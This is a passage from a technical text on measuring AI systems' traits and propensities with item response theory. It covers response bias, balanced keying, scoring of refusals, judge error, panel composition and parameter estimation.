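With all-forward keying, the system that always says yes gets the maximum score and looks like the strictest of the four. Balanced keying puts it in the middle, which is a smaller error, but it then gets the same score as the moderate system even though its answers contain no information about strictness. Counting the yes answers separately for the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items distinguishes the two systems.

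Some researchers advise against reversing items. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that people misread reversed items, and that the confusion can produce a second factor when there is only one trait. Negation causes part of this trouble, so it's better to describe the opposite behaviour in positive words than to insert "not". Moderate statements have no direction to reverse, and *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models (2026)* points out that the GGUM cannot fit their negated versions unless the analyst recodes the answers first.

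Keying is also easy to get wrong. Wachter and colleagues recoded 53 of their 105 statements as left-leaning, a nearly even split, but the 53 include a statement that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful, which most readers would place on the right. A wrongly keyed probe will often have a negative discrimination when the researcher fits the 2PL.

Probes that offer two options need the same balance in their layout. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of twenty language models with 224 short scenarios, each followed by two legitimate courses of action. The score is the share of choices at one end of the value scale. A simple text classifier could tell which option counted towards the score in 141 scenarios, and the second option was the one that counted in 129 of those. The order was fixed, so a language model that favours second options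 would get a higher score regardless of its values. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but the records don't show how many scenarios or which models it covered. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test in both orders.

If a system answers every probe in both orders, it should choose the first option half the time overall. The share of probes on which it picks a different answer when the order changes shows how often the layout determined the answer. Labels can matter separately from position, since a system may favour "A" wherever it appears. Swapping the contents of A and B cancels both preferences, but telling them apart takes all four combinations of order and label. Swapping doesn't remove differences in the text itself. The second options in *GYROval* were about six characters longer on average and contained more hedging, so the two options also need to match in length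 and tone.

### Trait and bias in 56 language models

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between language models comes from response bias. They tested 56 models (46 with open weights and 10 proprietary) on 29 instruments, each a scale or task for a single trait. Five instruments came from a personality inventory of 300 statements rated from 1 to 5, which 20,993 people had also completed. The other 24 measured risk preference through self-descriptions and choices between gambles, and 1,507 people had completed those. In the main condition, they asked each question in a new conversation.

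Their model for a rating x is

x = m + k(θ − m) + β + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, β is the respondent's bias towards high or low ratings, and ε is noise. (They write b for the bias, but b already stands for location here.) The average rating is then θ + β on forward items and 2m − θ + β on reverse items. For a respondent with θ = 4 and β = 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the averages are 4.5 and 2.5. Half their difference is 1, the distance of the trait from the midpoint. Half their sum is 3.5, which exceeds the midpoint by the bias.

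Across respondents, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is

Cov(forward, reverse) = σ_β² − σ_θ²

The correlation between respondents' forward and reverse averages is negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias.

| Trait | All 56 language models | Without 5 that gave one constant answer | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
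| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

When there is little noise, the share of the variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives 81–90% for the language models and 9–16% for people. The correlations barely changed when Meyer and colleagues left out the reverse items that contained a negation, so negation doesn't explain the result.

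These shares describe differences between respondents, not the size of each respondent's bias. If training had made all the language models about equally agreeable, even a small bias could account for most of the remaining differences between them. The estimated traits clustered near the midpoint, which raises the share. But the biases were also large in absolute terms. The mean bias across instruments with items of both kinds was 0.48 for the open-weight models and 0.23 for the proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human.

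The human figure overstates the gap, because averaging over thousands of people cancels biases in opposite directions. Compared with the median individual, the proprietary models had about the same bias on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, though less strongly than those of the open-weight models. Ten models are too few for firm conclusions, but they included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so the problem isn't confined to small models. Among the open-weight models, bias fell only slightly as size increased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait.

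The bias was also fairly stable within each model, at least across similar questionnaires, so it is a property of the model, though not the one the questionnaire is supposed to measure. A general habit of agreeing with the user doesn't explain it, because some models leaned towards high ratings and others towards low ones.

### How bias produces high reliability

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items n and their average correlation r̄:

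α = n r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) r̄)

Suppose 20 items measure no trait, but half of each item's variance comes from response bias. If all the items are forward-keyed, every pair correlates at 0.5 and alpha is 0.95, which most textbooks would call excellent. If ten are reverse-keyed and the researcher recodes them, the 90 pairs with the same keying still correlate at 0.5, but the 100 pairs with opposite keying correlate at −0.5. The average correlation drops to −0.03 and alpha becomes negative.

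The language models' answers followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items for the language models, compared with −0.41 for people. The language models' alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on the mostly forward-keyed instruments and around zero or below on the balanced ones. Reversing the answer scale for every item at once made little difference, because it leaves all the items pointing the same way.

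Contreras's questionnaire had alphas of at least 0.93 even though about half of the original statements were reverse-keyed. These high alphas don't rule out a dominant bias, because Contreras aligned the statements by the sign of their statistical loading, not by their intended keying. After that step, items that were correlated because of a shared bias would also give a high alpha.

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks where the language model chooses between gambles, so replacing self-descriptions with choices doesn't remove the problem. But one of these tasks is harder to interpret because the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses. A respondent who is cautious about gains and bold about losses, as many people are, could appear to favour one label.

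### A bias term for yes/no answers

For yes/no probes, the same idea adds one term to the 2PL. Let k be +1 for a forward probe and −1 for a reverse probe, and let the coded answer be 1 whenever it points to the high end of the trait. Then

P(1) = σ(a(θ − b) + kβ)

A system with a positive β leans towards yes, which raises its chance of a 1 on forward probes and lowers it on reverse probes. If every probe is forward-keyed and a = 1, the formula depends only on the sum θ + β, so no amount of data can separate strictness from yes-saying.

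With balanced keying, the forward and reverse probes give separate estimates of θ + β and θ − β. Suppose all probes have a = 1 and b = 0, and a system answers yes to nine of ten forward probes and five of ten reverse ones. Then θ + β = ln(9/1) = 2.20 and θ − β = ln(5/5) = 0, so θ and β are both 1.10. An ordinary Rasch model uses only the total, 14 coded 1s out of 20, and estimates θ as 0.85.

On a rating scale, balanced keying cancels the bias exactly, at least until ratings hit the end of the scale. With yes/no answers, the bias still pulls the score towards the middle, because probabilities can't go above 1. As the bias β grows, the total approaches half the number of probes, whatever the trait level θ. A middling score is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of β.

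The test based on the sign of the correlation still works here. The researcher computes each system's share of yes answers separately for forward and reverse probes, then correlates the two shares across the panel. A positive correlation means bias dominates. The formula (1 + ρ)/2 is less reliable here. With ten probes in each half, the share of yes answers has a standard error of up to 0.16, and this noise pulls the correlation towards zero. Meyer and colleagues had at least 24 items in each direction for every personality trait.

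The two halves should also have similar locations. If the forward probes are statements that almost every system accepts, an analysis that ignores location will give every system a positive β. A shift shared by the whole panel barely affects the correlation, but it makes each system's bias estimate wrong.

Adding a bias term, β, doesn't necessarily improve the scores. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, simulated balanced rating scales on which 40% of respondents answered some items carelessly. A model with a bias term fitted almost perfectly, while the ordinary model fitted worse as carelessness increased. Yet the ordinary model's scores correlated slightly better with the uncontaminated scores, averaging 0.93 against 0.90. β is mainly useful for identifying systems whose scores may be unreliable.

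Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five language models questions about legal texts that they had to answer with a literal yes or no. The wordings included "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. But for the "disagree" wording, he compares the number of "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in a neutral version, although answering "no" to the "disagree" wording corresponds to choosing the first option.

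The two wordings form a forward and a reverse probe, so a consistent system would say "no" to exactly half of the combined questions. In Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions, GPT-4o said "no" 51% of the time. The other four models said "no" between 35% and 40% of the time, so they leaned towards "yes". The counts can't show whether they favoured the word "yes" or had trouble with "disagree".

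### What to do with refusals

A refusal is coded 1 if the trait is refusal strictness and the probe is an actual request, because refusing is the behaviour being measured, but if the trait is political position, a refusal leaves the answer unknown. Suppose a system refuses 12 of 20 balanced probes, six forward and six reverse, and answers six of the other eight towards the right. With a = 1 and b = 0 for every probe, its estimated position depends heavily on how the researcher treats the refusals.

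| Treatment of the 12 refusals | Coded 1 (right) | θ |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 6 of 8 | 1.10 |
| Counted as "no" | 12 of 20 | 0.41 |
| Counted as "no", if all probes were forward-keyed | 6 of 20 | −0.85 |
| All counted as right | 18 of 20 | 2.20 |
| All counted as left | 6 of 20 | −0.85 |

Counting a refusal as "no" treats it as disagreement. If all items are keyed forward, so that "yes" always indicates more of the trait, this moves a system that refuses often toward the low end of the scale, while balanced keying moves it toward the middle.

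Refusals are easy to drop in an item response model, because the likelihood can be computed from the remaining answers. The model can estimate θ accurately even for a system that refuses all the probes with high locations, although the system's raw percentage changes.

Dropping refusals shifts the score when refusal depends on what the answer would have been. Suppose a system would give ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning answers, but its safety training suppresses half of the right-leaning ones. Five of the remaining 15 answers lean right, which gives θ = −0.69 instead of 0. If the training had suppressed half of both kinds, θ would have stayed at 0 with a larger standard error. One-sided and even suppression can produce similar refusal rates, so the rate alone doesn't show whether dropping refusals is safe.

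School tests face the same problem when students skip questions. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, simulated tests with 10% of answers missing. When students skipped only questions they would have got wrong, leaving out the skipped questions raised the estimated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations, while counting them as wrong caused no bias. When skipping depended on a general willingness to answer, and not on the answer itself, counting skipped questions as wrong lowered the average by 0.14, while leaving them out raised it by only 0.04. There is therefore often a good case for scoring a missing answer as 0 when measuring a capability. An opinion has no wrong answer, so researchers have no comparable basis for deciding how to score a refusal.

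*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models (2026)* treats answers lost to safety refusals, delays and rate limits as missing completely at random. That is plausible for rate limits but not for refusals, which tend to concentrate on sensitive subjects. Technical failures may also follow a pattern. In *MIRROR (2026)*, a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, the missing answers were not random. The benchmark's main effect, a reduction between two test conditions, was 72.9% when missing answers were dropped and 55.5% when they were counted as incorrect.

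### Refusal as a stage of its own

Instead of fitting refusals into the yes/no code, a researcher can treat the response as two decisions, whether to answer and then what to answer:

P(refuse) = σ(c(φ − d))

P(1, given an answer) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here φ is the system's tendency to refuse, d is the level of φ at which a system refuses the probe half the time, and c is the probe's discrimination for refusing. The system gets a separate score for refusing, so refusing to answer a political question is no longer mistaken for a moderate view.

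Wachter and colleagues used this approach on ChatGPT 3.5, a small Llama model, and versions of both that they had trained to be liberal or conservative. They used another language model, Mistral Small, to sort the free-text replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They modeled refusals with a 2PL and the remaining answers with a model for ordered categories. (Their printed formulas have 1 − exp in the denominator where a logistic curve needs 1 + exp.) The original ChatGPT refused 92.55% of the time and the original Llama 55.02%. For the four retrained versions, the rate ranged from 0.42% to 12.56%.

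They conclude that ChatGPT is far less ideologically biased than earlier studies had suggested. The refusal rate does show that it mostly avoided taking sides, which a forced-choice test would have hidden. But at that rate it answered only about eight of the 105 statements in each pass, and its political position score depends on those eight.

Separating the stages doesn't by itself correct that score. If the researcher fits the two equations separately, the second uses only the answered probes, so the estimate of θ is the same as if the refusals had been dropped. A joint model can let φ and θ correlate, so that the tendency to refuse helps to estimate the position. It still assumes that, for given φ and θ, refusal doesn't depend on the withheld answer. Robitzsch describes an extension, the Mislevy–Wu model, in which the answer itself can affect the chance of responding. Because the withheld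 answers are unobserved, the estimate of that effect depends heavily on the model's other assumptions.

Joint models also need many respondents. In *Estimability before accuracy*, Özdemir (2026) simulated 20-question tests with 15% of the answers missing. With 40 respondents, the two-stage model gave a usable solution in at most 5% of runs, compared with about 20% for a 2PL that left out the missing answers. With 200 respondents, both almost always gave a usable solution and were about equally accurate. For a panel of a few dozen AI systems, it's more practical to drop the refusals, report each system's refusal rate next to its score, and recompute the score with all refusals coded 1 and then all coded 0. If the ranking stays the same in both cases, it doesn't depend on how the refusals were coded.

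### "Neither" answers and judge errors

An answer of "neither" may express a position halfway between the two sides, but it may also reflect uncertainty, confusion about the question or evasion. Wachter and colleagues left out a middle category because people use such categories in all these ways. When a system argues both sides at length and picks neither, the coder should record that as a separate category. The coder can record a clearly stated middle position as "no", because the system does not accept the statement. With balanced keying, answers of "no" to both forward and reverse probes correctly place the system in the middle, but they also make it look like a habitual no-sayer.

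Free-text answers need a judge, human or machine, to turn them into 0s and 1s, and judges make mistakes. If the judge codes a true 0 as 1 with probability f and a true 1 as 0 with probability g, the curve for the coded answer becomes

P(coded 1) = f + (1 − f − g)σ(a(θ − b))

The curve now runs from f to 1 − g instead of from 0 to 1. With f = g = 0.1, a system that refuses 90% of requests appears to refuse 82%, which lowers its Rasch position from 2.20 to 1.52 when b = 0. Equal error rates therefore pull extreme systems towards the middle. When the rates are unequal, the whole panel shifts. For example, if every helpful answer has a long disclaimer and the judge mistakes 10% of these answers for refusals, a system that refuses 5% of requests appears to refuse 14.5%.

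When f and g are known and the same for all systems, the researcher can put them into the formula. Errors that differ between systems are more damaging, because they can change the ranking. The mistake just described will affect a system that adds many disclaimers more than one that adds none.

Contreras tested several automatic measures against ratings by 151 people. Contreras discarded a count of typical refusal phrases because it correlated negatively rather than positively (−0.42) with how guarded people found the language models. Ratings by a group of three language-model judges agreed better with the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.51 across five traits. But the judges' ratings of verbosity followed the word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44).

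Judges can have response biases of their own, so Contreras randomly switched between forward and reverse wording in the rating statements. To estimate f and g, people can code a random sample of each system's answers without seeing the judge's codes. If the sample contains 100 true 0s and the judge coded ten of them as 1, the estimate of f is 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Estimating g requires enough true 1s as well. For systems that rarely refuse, the sample should therefore include extra answers that the judge coded as refusals, with weights to correct for the oversampling.

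## Choosing the AI systems and fitting the model

After writing the probes, the researcher chooses a panel of AI systems to answer them. The panel's answers determine the location and discrimination of every probe, so the choice of panel affects all later scores, including those of systems outside it.

### What counts as one system

For each row of the response matrix, the researcher should record the exact version of the weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the provider and the date, because a product name alone doesn't identify a respondent. For an agent, the researcher should also record the scaffold, the software that lets a language model use tools and work in several steps. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that results on agent benchmarks depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. For propensities, the system prompt can matter as much as the model. Romero-Alvarado and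 colleagues moved the same weights from one end of a scale to the other by changing the prompt, so one set of weights can supply several rows, each with its own θ.

The query date matters because providers change the model they serve without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks, and later queried some of the models again. One system's coded answers to TruthfulQA, a test of whether systems repeat common falsehoods, had changed on 33.6% of the questions after two months, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling. For many systems, a change of 33.6% would be much weaker evidence of an update, because with TruthfulQA's automatic judge the median system disagreed with itself on 25% of the questions across repeated runs. With another benchmark's judge, the median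 was 2.8%.

Two names can also refer to the same system. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries whose answers differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of the probes, while each entry's own answers differed across repeated runs on 10.0–10.2%, so the two entries probably run the same weights. Researchers can check for hidden duplicates this way if they have asked each system the same probes twice.

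### Near-copies in the panel

Near-duplicates are a problem as well as exact ones, because many language models are lightly modified versions of a few originals. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) analysed 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard for models with downloadable weights. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The entries contained 869 distinct checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) and only 50 combinations of base family and size.

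Paquin and Jain consider this redundancy harmless for the probes' parameters but not for statistics that count systems. For example, 22% of the top 50 systems on the whole benchmark dropped out of the top 50 on its science and mathematics questions, and this figure rose to 28.8% after they removed the duplicates.

Near-copies can affect the probes' parameters too. If two versions of one model share a quirk, such as a fact that both learned wrongly, their answers to that probe are not separate pieces of evidence. For groups of m related systems, survey statisticians approximate the effective number of respondents by

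N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is here the correlation between the answers of two relatives to the same probe, once θ is taken into account. If the 1,000 entries formed 50 equal groups of 20, a ρ of 0.1 would leave about 345 effective respondents and a ρ of 0.5 only 95.

The next table shows the resulting errors for a probe with a = 1 and b = 0. The figures are for independent systems whose positions are known exactly and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so real errors will be larger.

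| Independent systems | Standard error of b | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With 30 systems, the researcher can barely tell a probe with a discrimination of 1 from one with 0.5 or 1.5. The error in estimated discrimination shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of respondents. Takayama and Shimizu found the same rate in simulations with 100 to 1,000 respondents.

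Paquin and Jain checked their estimates by dividing the panel at random into two halves of 500 and fitting each half separately. The two sets of question locations correlated at 0.992. But a random split puts systems from the same family in both halves, so it can't be used to test how far the locations depend on which families are in the panel. For a more informative comparison, they fitted 99 older systems, such as Pythia and Llama 2, separately from 606 newer ones. The correlation fell to 0.832, and noise in panels of this size would only have lowered it to 0.967, so some questions had become easier or harder relative to the rest.

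Families also differed when Paquin and Jain compared systems of similar ability, with 30% to 45% of the questions behaving at least moderately differently for the Yi, Mixtral and Solar families than for Llama. A panel of mostly Llama variants would therefore give somewhat different locations from a panel of Mixtral variants, however many entries each contained.

A leaderboard contains whatever people chose to upload, so the researcher should select from it. It's sensible to remove duplicates, keep only a few systems from each family, and then refit the model several times, leaving out one family each time, to check how much each system's score depends on its relatives. The panel of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is more varied than most, but 36 of its 192 entries are Qwen models from Alibaba. It also includes Llama Guard 4, which is built to label text as safe or unsafe rather than to act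 as an assistant, so its answers to a harmful request are hard to interpret as strictness.

The panel also has to cover the range of the trait. If 15 systems are near θ = −2, another 15 are near θ = 2, and a probe separates the two groups perfectly, the probe's location could be almost anywhere in the gap. Adding prompted or retrained versions of existing systems can fill such gaps. But a system told to be strict may refuse different requests from one that its developer trained to be strict, so the researcher should check that the probes' parameters are similar with and without these versions.

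### Fixing the zero, the unit and the direction

The unit of the scale is as arbitrary as its zero. For any m and any positive s, the researcher can replace the parameters by

θ* = (θ − m)/s, b* = (b − m)/s, a* = s·a

and a*(θ* − b*) equals a(θ − b), so every probability stays the same. Take a system at θ = 6 and a probe with a = 0.5 and b = 4, which gives σ(1) = 0.73. With m = 2 and s = 4, the system moves to 1, the probe's location to 0.5 and its discrimination to 2, and the probability is still σ(1). Statisticians call the choice of one version "identification".

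The direction of the scale is arbitrary too. Reversing the signs of θ, a and b together leaves a(θ − b) unchanged, so the strictest system could have either the highest or the lowest score. Assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 fixes the zero and the unit but not the direction, because −θ has the same mean and standard deviation. If the model is fitted several times from random starting points, some runs may come out reversed, and averaging them with the others would pull every system's score toward zero.

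The usual way to fix the direction is to require all discriminations to be positive, as *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* does. It presents a theorem that this fixes the order of the systems, the discriminations and the probes' intercepts. That is true for the systems and discriminations, but the order of the intercepts (−ab in the notation used here) is fixed only if the zero is also fixed. Moving the zero by m adds a·m to each intercept, which can change their order. It doesn't change the order of the locations, so they are the safer basis for ranking probes.

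For propensities, requiring positive discriminations can hide wrongly keyed probes. Such a probe would normally have a negative discrimination, but the constraint holds it near zero, so it looks merely uninformative. These mistakes become visible if the model is first fitted with free signs, using one clearly keyed probe or one pair of systems to set the direction.

Researchers can set the zero and unit of the θ scale using the whole panel or named systems. Using the panel's mean and standard deviation is simple, but the scale then changes with the panel. Suppose 30 systems have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher adds ten strict ones at θ = 2. The mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.22, so a system previously at 0 moves to −0.41 although its behaviour is the same. Takayama and Shimizu avoided this when combining two leaderboards by setting the mean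 and standard deviation on eligible systems from the larger leaderboard only. They did this separately for each MMLU subject, so a θ of 1 in psychology can't be compared with a θ of 1 in algebra.

Two named anchor systems fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. If the anchors have positions of −0.4 and 1.2 on the panel's scale and the researcher defines them as −1 and +1, a system at 0.8 becomes −1 + 2 × (0.8 + 0.4)/1.6 = 0.5. The anchors should be far apart, so that an error in the distance between them stretches or compresses the scale less. They should also have downloadable weights, so that later researchers can run them again and a provider can't change them.

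In the Rasch model, setting every a to 1 fixes the scale's unit and direction, so the researcher only has to set the zero. A researcher who also forces θ to have a standard deviation of 1 is assuming how much the systems differ, and that assumption may be wrong.

### Ways to estimate the parameters

Programs for item response models use quite different methods to estimate θ, a and b. They differ most in how they handle uncertainty.

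| Method | What it does | What it gives for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Joint maximum likelihood | Finds the θ, a and b that make the whole matrix most probable | Nothing by default; standard errors take a separate calculation |
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Averages over an assumed distribution of θ, finds the best a and b, then scores the systems | Standard errors for probes; those for θ usually treat the probes' parameters as exact |
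| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws thousands of plausible sets of θ, a and b | Intervals that include the uncertainty about the probes |
| Variational inference | Finds the simple distribution closest to the one that Monte Carlo would sample | Intervals that are often too narrow |
| Neural estimator | Trains networks that predict the answers | Often only single values |

**Joint maximum likelihood** is the most direct method. Its errors in the probes' parameters are serious only when each respondent answers few questions, but they don't vanish as respondents accumulate, because every new respondent adds another unknown θ. Statisticians have long distrusted the method for this reason, and Paquin and Jain reject it on the same grounds. With two Rasch probes, it estimates the distance between their locations as twice the true value, while with 100 probes it overestimates distances by about 1%.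 A system that answers 14,042 questions therefore has a very well-determined θ. AI data is more limited in the number of answers per probe, because each probe has only as many answers as there are systems.

**Marginal maximum likelihood** removes the individual positions from the calculation. It treats each θ as a draw from a normal distribution with density φ and maximises

L(a, b) = Πᵢ ∫ [Πⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ, aⱼ, bⱼ)] φ(θ) dθ

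where i runs over systems and j over probes. As *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* explains, this requires knowing only how respondents are distributed along the scale, not where each one is. The usual algorithm starts from a guess at the probes' parameters and alternates between two steps. In the E-step, it works out from each system's answers how probable each point on a grid of θ values is. Summing over systems gives an expected number of systems, and of 1s for each probe, at every grid point. In the M-step, it fits each probe's curve to these expected counts. It repeats both steps until the curves stop changing.

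The integral must include all of a system's answers together. *Variational Item Response Theory* (Wu, Davis and colleagues, 2020) writes it for one answer at a time. Taken literally, that formula would use only each probe's share of 1s, which isn't enough to estimate the probe's discrimination.

Bayesian methods give each parameter a prior, which is its probability distribution before the researcher sees the answers. Combining the priors with the likelihood gives the posterior, the joint distribution of all the parameters given the answers. **Markov chain Monte Carlo** draws samples from the posterior by moving step by step through the possible parameter values. The researcher can see in these samples whether the distribution of a system's θ has two separate peaks, or whether θ depends heavily on the discrimination of one probe.

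**Variational inference** replaces sampling with optimisation. It chooses a family of simple distributions and finds the member that differs least from the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lalor and colleagues used a separate normal distribution for each θ and each b. This is fast, but it treats the parameters as independent when they aren't. If two parameters have a joint normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each only 44% of its true standard deviation. Paquin and Jain, who fitted MMLU this way, acknowledge that their intervals understate the spread and advise readers to rely on the estimates instead.

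**Neural estimators** use networks to compute the parameters instead of fitting each one separately. Wu and colleagues train a network that takes a row of answers and returns a distribution for θ, so scoring another respondent needs no new optimisation. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a pseudo-Siamese design, in which one branch produces the systems' abilities, the other produces the probes' parameters, and both train together.

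The last two methods attract interest mainly because they are fast. In simulations by Wu and colleagues with 1.56 million respondents, Monte Carlo sampling took 217 hours and their variational network took 800 seconds. Few AI panels are large enough to need this speed. The 2PL has one unknown per system and two per probe, so 30 systems and 200 probes give 430 unknowns, which an ordinary computer can handle. With only 100 respondents, the network recovered the true positions less accurately than Monte Carlo sampling, because it needs about 500 respondents for training. Wu and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo sampling when data are scarce, as they are in most studies of propensities.

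### Small panels and large benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared marginal maximum likelihood, Monte Carlo, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese network under conditions typical of AI data. They simulated responses from three item response models, using probe parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, so they knew the true values the methods should recover. Across 18,000 simulation conditions, the classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could finish but give unreliable rankings and probe parameters when the panel of AI systems was small or the systems' abilities weren't normally distributed.

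The same difficulty with size occurs with real data. Lalor and Rodriguez (2022) introduced *py-irt*, a Python package for variational inference, and compared it with mirt, a popular R package that uses marginal maximum likelihood. Beyond 1,000 questions, mirt did not reliably finish. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, mirt worked on leaderboard benchmarks of 541 and 756 questions with 2,211 systems, but failed on all four benchmarks with more than 1,000 questions. The variational package ran but was much less accurate than the other methods in simulations, so the paper left it out of the comparison on real benchmarks.

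The number of probes alone doesn't rule out marginal maximum likelihood, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used it on a benchmark of 1,318. A likely source of trouble is the grid of θ values at which the program evaluates the likelihood. With 12,000 Rasch probes at b = 0, the standard error of an average system's position is 0.018. If the grid has 61 points between −6 and 6, the points are 0.2 apart, and a system's plausible range fits between two of them. The algorithm then sorts systems into a few bins and loses the differences within each bin. A finer grid around each system's likely position avoids this.

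A fast program can return a complete table of bad estimates without the warning that a failure to converge gives. To check the estimates, the researcher can repeat the approach of Jiang and colleagues on a small scale, using the fitted θ, a and b to generate 100 artificial matrices with the same numbers of systems and probes, then refitting the model to each one. If the refits often put two systems in the wrong order, the real data can't support a claim about which is higher. Because the artificial matrices use the fitted θ values, including any clusters, the check also shows whether an unusual distribution of θ causes errors. It will still be too optimistic for a panel with many near-copies, because the artificial systems are independent.

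### Discriminations that run to infinity

Maximum likelihood can fail to give a finite estimate even on a small matrix. Suppose six systems are at −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the lower three answer a probe with 0 and the upper three with 1. With b = 0, the probability of these six answers is 0.14 if a = 1, 0.59 if a = 3 and 0.99 if a = 10. A steeper curve always fits better, so the value of a that the program reports depends on its iteration limit or numerical precision. If every system gives the same answer, the estimated location goes to plus or minus infinity.

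Perfect separation is more common in small panels of AI systems, and among thousands of probes, some will separate the systems perfectly by luck. A researcher who picks the most discriminating probes for a shorter test will pick these first.

A prior prevents this by making extreme values improbable in advance. If ln(a) in the example has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the estimate settles at about 1.44. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this kind of prior, called log-normal, for discrimination and a normal prior for the intercept. Without priors, their fits reached the iteration limit on most of the eight benchmarks.

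They tested the effect by randomly splitting the panel in half and fitting the model to each half separately. They selected the 25 probes with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits.

| Benchmark of harmful requests | Discrimination kept without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
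| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without priors, most of the apparent sharpness of the best probes was noise, so the raw estimates are misleading. The improvement with priors is harder to interpret. A prior pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same value, which raises the percentage even if it doesn't help identify the sharpest probes. If the prior forced every discrimination to 1, the probes would keep 100%. This is less of a concern here because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the discriminations unchanged. It would still be worth checking whether the two halves rank the probes in a similar order and whether the fit from one half predicts the answers in the other. Splitting by developer would be stricter than splitting at random, for the same reason as with MMLU.

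The Rasch model assumes that all items have equal discriminations, and the evidence on whether this is too restrictive is mixed. On the same eight benchmarks, likelihood-ratio tests rejected the assumption every time, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters heavily, selected the Rasch model on seven.

A prior matters more when each probe has fewer answers. Paquin and Jain assumed that question locations have a standard deviation of 1, but with 1,000 systems the estimated locations had a standard deviation of 2.24 and ranged from −5.00 to 7.12. With 30 systems, the prior would have kept many of these estimates much closer to zero. It's therefore worth refitting with a prior twice as wide and reporting any ranks that change. A very wide prior does little to prevent extreme estimates. In the *py-irt* example, all three respondents who saw one of the questions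 answered it correctly. Its estimated location is −4.38, although the answers themselves set no lower limit.

### Using answer probabilities

A 0 or 1 discards information if the researcher can see how close the decision was. Before a language model prints its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the prompt requires an immediate "A" or "B", the researcher can take the probabilities of the two letters and rescale them to add up to 1. Takayama and Shimizu put the resulting fraction q in the place of the coded answer y. With μ = σ(a(θ − b)), the fit minimises

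−Σ [q ln μ + (1 − q) ln(1 − μ)]

This is the ordinary 2PL likelihood when q is exactly 0 or 1. For values in between, it is no longer the probability of the data, but it still gives sensible estimates if the average q equals μ. Standard errors need a formula that doesn't assume q has the variance of a yes/no answer.

Using probabilities instead of yes/no answers reduces noise, because a fraction between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a yes/no answer with the same average. In simulations with 100 questions, Takayama and Shimizu started with 100 respondents that gave yes/no answers. Adding 50 that gave probabilities reduced the uncertainty of the question parameters slightly more than adding another 100 that gave yes/no answers. How many yes/no respondents each probability respondent can replace depends on how noisy the probabilities are, and they chose that noise level instead of measuring it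 on real systems.

Mixing the two kinds of answer can also make estimates less accurate. When Takayama and Shimizu added binary respondents to 100 that supplied probabilities, the errors in the question parameters initially grew, because the method gives a noisy answer the same weight as a precise one. Whichever kind of respondent they added, the precision of the original respondents' estimated positions changed little, since those respondents' own answers stayed the same.

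The assumption about averages is more likely to fail than the statistics. Suppose a system assigns probability 0.6 to the correct option on each of ten questions with a = 1 and b = 0. The estimate of θ from these probabilities is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the researcher instead turns off sampling randomness and records the chosen option, the system gets all ten right and the estimate is infinite.

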